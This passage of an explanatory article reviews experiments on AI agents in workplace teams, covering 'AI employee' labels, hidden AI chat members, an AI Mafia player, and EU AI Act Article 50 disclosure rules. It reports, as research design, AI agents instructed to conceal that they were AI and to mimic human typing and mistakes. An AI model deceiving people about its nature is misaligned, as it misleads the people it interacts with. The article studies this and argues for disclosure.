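About a week later, 813 of them completed the experiment and passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with deliberate errors, either job descriptions or budget reports. Managers in the same field got the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied the introduction. Some managers read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Others read that the author was an employee who reported to them, either an AI named ALEX-3 or a human named Alex.

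The researchers measured accuracy with a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the passages a manager flagged that are errors, and recall is the share of all errors that the manager flagged. Suppose the documents contain 15 errors and a manager flags ten passages, six of them correctly. Precision is 0.6, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.48, which is also the average F1 for managers in the AI tool group.

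Across all managers, the label had no significant effect on any main outcome. The table shows the results after Wiles and colleagues split the managers by whether their company had AI agents on its organization chart. Each figure is the change when the author was labelled an "AI employee" instead of an "AI tool", with the AI tool group's average in brackets.

| | No AI agents on the chart | AI agents on the chart |
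|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | +0.02 (0.49) | −0.07 (0.44) |
| Managers who asked for a second review | −3 points (45%) | +22 points (50%) |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | +1 point (62%) | −9 points (51%) |
| Responsibility managers assigned to the AI | +2 points (12%) | +8 points (19%) |

In Dunham (2026), *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explains the result by comparing the AI to a spreadsheet. People who find an error in a spreadsheet think they made a mistake, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might think Steve had made it. One manager told the researchers about a company's AI agent called Kevin. When something goes wrong there, people ask why Kevin made a mistake, according to Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*.

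The widely reported 16% drop in error catching is the fall in F1 from 0.44, so it doesn't mean that managers caught 16% fewer errors. Both precision and recall fell. The managers still assigned about 42% of the responsibility to themselves and 27% to the AI.

Wiles told Dunham that managers were "kicking it down the road" when they made the extra requests for review, but some of these requests may have come from managers who correctly sensed that they had done badly. A request earned money if the manager had caught fewer than half of the errors and cost money if they had caught most of them. With an average F1 of 0.44, many managers had probably caught fewer than half.

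One reason to wait for a repeat of the experiment is the small sample. If 23% of the 813 managers came from companies with AI agents on their charts, that is about 187 people, or roughly 62 for each introduction. Another reason is that the companies chose whether to put AI on the chart, so the pattern could come from some other difference between them. Wiles and colleagues checked whether managers' own use of AI, their industry or the size of their company could explain it, and none did, but other differences still could.

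The introductions also differed in more than the word "employee". In the tool group's introduction, managers had recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it themselves. ALEX-3 was introduced with a name, a place on the chart and six months in the job. Managers could reasonably check a colleague of six months less closely than a tool they had just started using, so the experiment can't show what a human-sounding name does by itself. Google's teams disagreed about their agent's friendly manner, so a human-sounding name may well reassure some colleagues and irritate others.

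Krass also writes that treating agents as employees erodes trust and professional identity. In the researchers' March 2026 draft, the finding about trust is a correlation in the survey. Managers whose leaders described AI in more employee-like terms had less trust in how it would be used, but they were also more optimistic about AI. In the experiment, the label didn't change managers' excitement about AI, their wish to adopt it or their worries about their jobs.

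Other research suggests that responsibility can shift in the opposite direction. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) warns that pairing an employee with an AI can lead people to hold the employee mainly responsible. In the same office, a manager could feel less responsible for an agent's mistakes while everyone else holds the manager more responsible. Wiles advises companies to give every agent a human owner who answers for what it does, which would help in either case.

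### Hidden AIs in groups of three

*The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* describes an experiment in which 905 people discussed a problem by text for ten minutes in groups of three. Some groups were all human, while others had one or two AI members. Everyone appeared as Kevin, Stuart or Bob, and the researchers didn't mention that any of them might be an AI.

The AI members were told never to reveal that they were AI, and to write casually with occasional small mistakes. About every 25 seconds, an agent had a 50% chance of posting, which averages roughly 12 messages in ten minutes. An agent could not post more than three messages in a row.

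Afterwards, participants said whether they thought each of the others was a human or an AI, or that they weren't sure. They recognised 30.8% of the AI members. But they also called 27.6% of the humans AIs, so recognition was barely better than guessing. One simple measure subtracts the false alarms from the correct identifications:

30.8% − 27.6% = 3.2 percentage points

Perfect detection would score 100 and guessing 0. Even the score people got may overstate what they noticed during the chat, because the question suggested that some of the others might be AIs.

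The AI members were either supportive, often encouraging and agreeing with others, or contrarian, questioning assumptions and disagreeing. The contrarian agents were not meant to be abusive. The table compares groups of two humans and one AI with all-human groups, with differences given in standard deviations. Psychological safety is how safe people feel taking risks and speaking up in the group. Two raters who didn't know which groups had an AI scored discussion quality.

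| | Supportive AI | Contrarian AI |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | +0.15 (could be chance) | −0.67 |
| Quality of the discussion | +0.59 | −0.86 |

The contrarian agent had a clear benefit in only one of the three tasks. In that task, people imagined that they had crashed somewhere remote and freezing, and ranked salvaged items by usefulness, working alone before and after a group discussion. People who had a contrarian AI in their group improved by 0.88 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. There was no such gain in the other two tasks, an ethical dilemma and a film plot. An organiser who wants a devil's advocate may therefore have to choose between better answers and a more comfortable group, at least for problems with a right answer.

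The supportive agent did much better in this experiment than the encouraging one did in the student teams. The students knew their agent was an AI, which may have made its praise less welcome, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

The researchers' conclusion that disclosure alone is insufficient goes further than their experiment supports. They reached it because an agent's manner affected people whether or not they identified the agent. But guessing correctly after a discussion is different from knowing from the start, which none of the groups did.

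### Spotting the AI in a game of Mafia

In Mafia, a few players secretly belong to the mafia and the others are bystanders. Each round, everyone discusses who the mafia might be and votes somebody out, and then the mafia secretly eliminate a bystander. Players who talk constantly or hardly at all can look suspicious, so the game is a good test of how well an agent chooses when to speak.

Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025), in *Time to Talk*, put one AI agent in each of 21 text-based games. The human players knew that one player was an AI, but not which one. The agent ran on a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and worked as follows:

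1. The software showed the model the chat so far, with the times of the messages, and asked it to choose between waiting and sending a message.
2. The wording of the question depended on how much the agent had already said. If its share of the messages was below 1/*n*, where *n* was the number of players still in the game, the prompt encouraged it to talk. If its share was higher, the prompt told it to give others their turn.
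3. If the model chose to send, a second prompt asked it for a short, casual message.
4. The software waited one second for each word, to imitate typing, and then posted the message.

With eight players left, an equal share is 12.5%. An agent that had written three of 30 messages (10%) would get the encouraging prompt, and one that had written five (17%) would get the other prompt. The target rises as players leave, whereas the cap in the student teams was fixed at 30%. Unlike the facilitator in the hiring experiment, the agent didn't check whether anyone had posted while it was writing, so its message could arrive too late to be relevant.

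The agent sent an average of 4.3 messages per daytime discussion, compared with 4.5 for a human player, and the gaps between its messages were similar to people's.

After each game, the human players guessed which player was the AI, and 59.6% of them were right. Eckhaus and colleagues describe this as a struggle to detect the agent, but it is far better than chance. A player can rule themselves out, so the chance of a lucky guess in a game of *n* players is

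1 ÷ (n − 1)

The games had 7 to 12 players, including the agent, so a random guess would be right 17% of the time in the smallest games and 9% in the largest. At the average size of 7.86 players, chance is about 15%, and players were right roughly four times as often as that.

People probably identified the agent more by its wording than by its timing. Its messages averaged 10.7 words, compared with 4.2 for people, and it repeated itself more often. Once they knew which player it was, people rated its timing 3.2 out of 5 and its similarity to a human 2.6. Practice may also have helped, since people played an average of 2.25 games and were told after each one which player was the agent.

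Players in the Mafia games were much better at spotting the AI than the groups of three, even though the agent in those groups decided when to speak by coin flip. The Mafia players had been told that exactly one player was an AI, and the game gave them a reason to study everyone closely. The models and prompts also differed, so it isn't clear how much the warning helped. In the advertising experiment, nearly everyone realised that their partner was an AI, although it had instructions to pretend otherwise. Organisers therefore can't count on keeping an AI member secret.

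### Does a label help people trust an AI correctly?

None of these experiments compared groups that knew about an AI member with groups that had the same AI but didn't know it. The evidence that disclosure makes people less trusting or less willing to cooperate is therefore indirect.

In the spacecraft experiment, teams with an expert they believed to be an AI flew worse than teams made up only of beginners, although the teams differed in other ways. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* also cites earlier research in which people who suspected that an AI had written a message were less satisfied, even when the AI had improved the communication. However, managers in Wiles and colleagues' full sample reviewed the documents about equally well whether they thought the author was ALEX-3 or a human. An AI label can apparently matter much more in a fast joint task than in a document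 review.

Lower trust is only harmful if people trusted the AI the right amount before. The agent in the earlier example is right about hotel prices 95% of the time and about promises 60% of the time. If a group thinks the agent is human and expects it to be right 80% of the time on both, the group trusts it 15 points too little on prices and 20 points too much on promises. If an AI label lowers that trust to 70%, the errors become 25 points and 10 points. The total error stays at 35 points because the label lowers trust equally for a task the agent is good at and one it is bad at.

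People therefore can't judge how much to trust an agent from its label alone. The label can prompt them to ask how reliable the agent is, but they need its record on each kind of task to answer. A label can also mislead. In the "AI employee" experiment, it led some managers to check the same documents less accurately.

The better arguments for disclosure don't depend on performance. People may want to decide for themselves what they say in front of an AI, and they can't ask who is responsible for an agent if they think it is a human colleague. Secrecy also harms the humans in a group, because they can be mistaken for AIs. In the groups of three, people took more than a quarter of their human teammates for AIs, and people would have more reason for such suspicions in an office where any colleague might secretly be one. These reasons seem good enough to disclose by default, even if some groups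 then cooperate a little less well. The most plausible exception is research in which participants consent to take part and learn the truth afterwards.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. A provider is usually the company that sells the system under its own name, but a company that builds an agent for its own staff also counts. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

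The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the EU published an amendment to the AI Act on July 24 that did not postpone the duty. The amendment gave providers of existing systems until December 2 to meet a separate requirement to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets the rules. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Several situations fall outside the duty:

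- **The AI is obvious.** It must be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Commission limits this to cases with almost no doubt, such as an internal assistant for trained staff who know that they are using AI.
- **The law authorises the system for detecting or investigating crimes.** This exception doesn't cover systems that the public can use to report crimes.
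- **The system exists only for scientific research.** The Commission's example is an experiment on whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. Research ethics and data protection rules still apply.
- **A person reviews the AI's text and sends it as their own message.** The recipient is then dealing with the person. A token check by a human isn't enough.

The Commission also lists notices that are not enough on their own. Calling the system an "assistant" is too vague, and a sentence in the terms and conditions is too easy to miss. An AI agent must also disclose whom it is acting for.

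### On a panel and in a team chat

If a European conference puts an AI on a panel, the other panelists, the moderator and anyone who asks it a question interact with it directly, so under Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act they must be told that it is an AI. A clear introduction would probably be enough. Article 50(1) may not cover people who only listen, because they aren't interacting with the AI.

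A separate rule on deep fakes can protect these listeners. If the audience could mistake the panelist's AI-generated face for a real person's, whoever puts the panelist on stage has to disclose that the face is artificial. The rule almost certainly wouldn't cover the blue circle that Charlie's team used, but it might cover an AI-generated version of the human video they rejected. A permanent label on the screen is the safest choice, because some of the audience will arrive after the introduction.

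Article 50 of the EU AI Act would not have required Aptima to reveal Charlie's two operators. Providers must disclose that a machine is speaking, but not that people are choosing its words. A conference could therefore comply and still leave its audience with a false idea of what the AI can do.

In a team chat, the exception for trained staff may cover an agent that only colleagues use. Relying on it becomes risky once a client, a contractor or an untrained new employee joins, because the Commission counts each person's first interaction separately. A notice posted when the agent was added won't reach people who join later. A badge next to the agent's name on every message would, and it is easy to add.

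If the agent emails a customer, it has to disclose that it is an AI and which company it represents. The duty doesn't apply if an employee asks the agent for a draft, checks it properly and sends it from their own account.

The Commission says the duty is meant to help people calibrate their trust in AI and avoid relying on it too much. A badge that said "AI employee" would presumably satisfy the law, since it states that the colleague is artificial, but in some companies that label was associated with less accurate checking. A more useful badge would read "AI agent, managed by Dana in finance", which gives colleagues a person to ask when the numbers look wrong.
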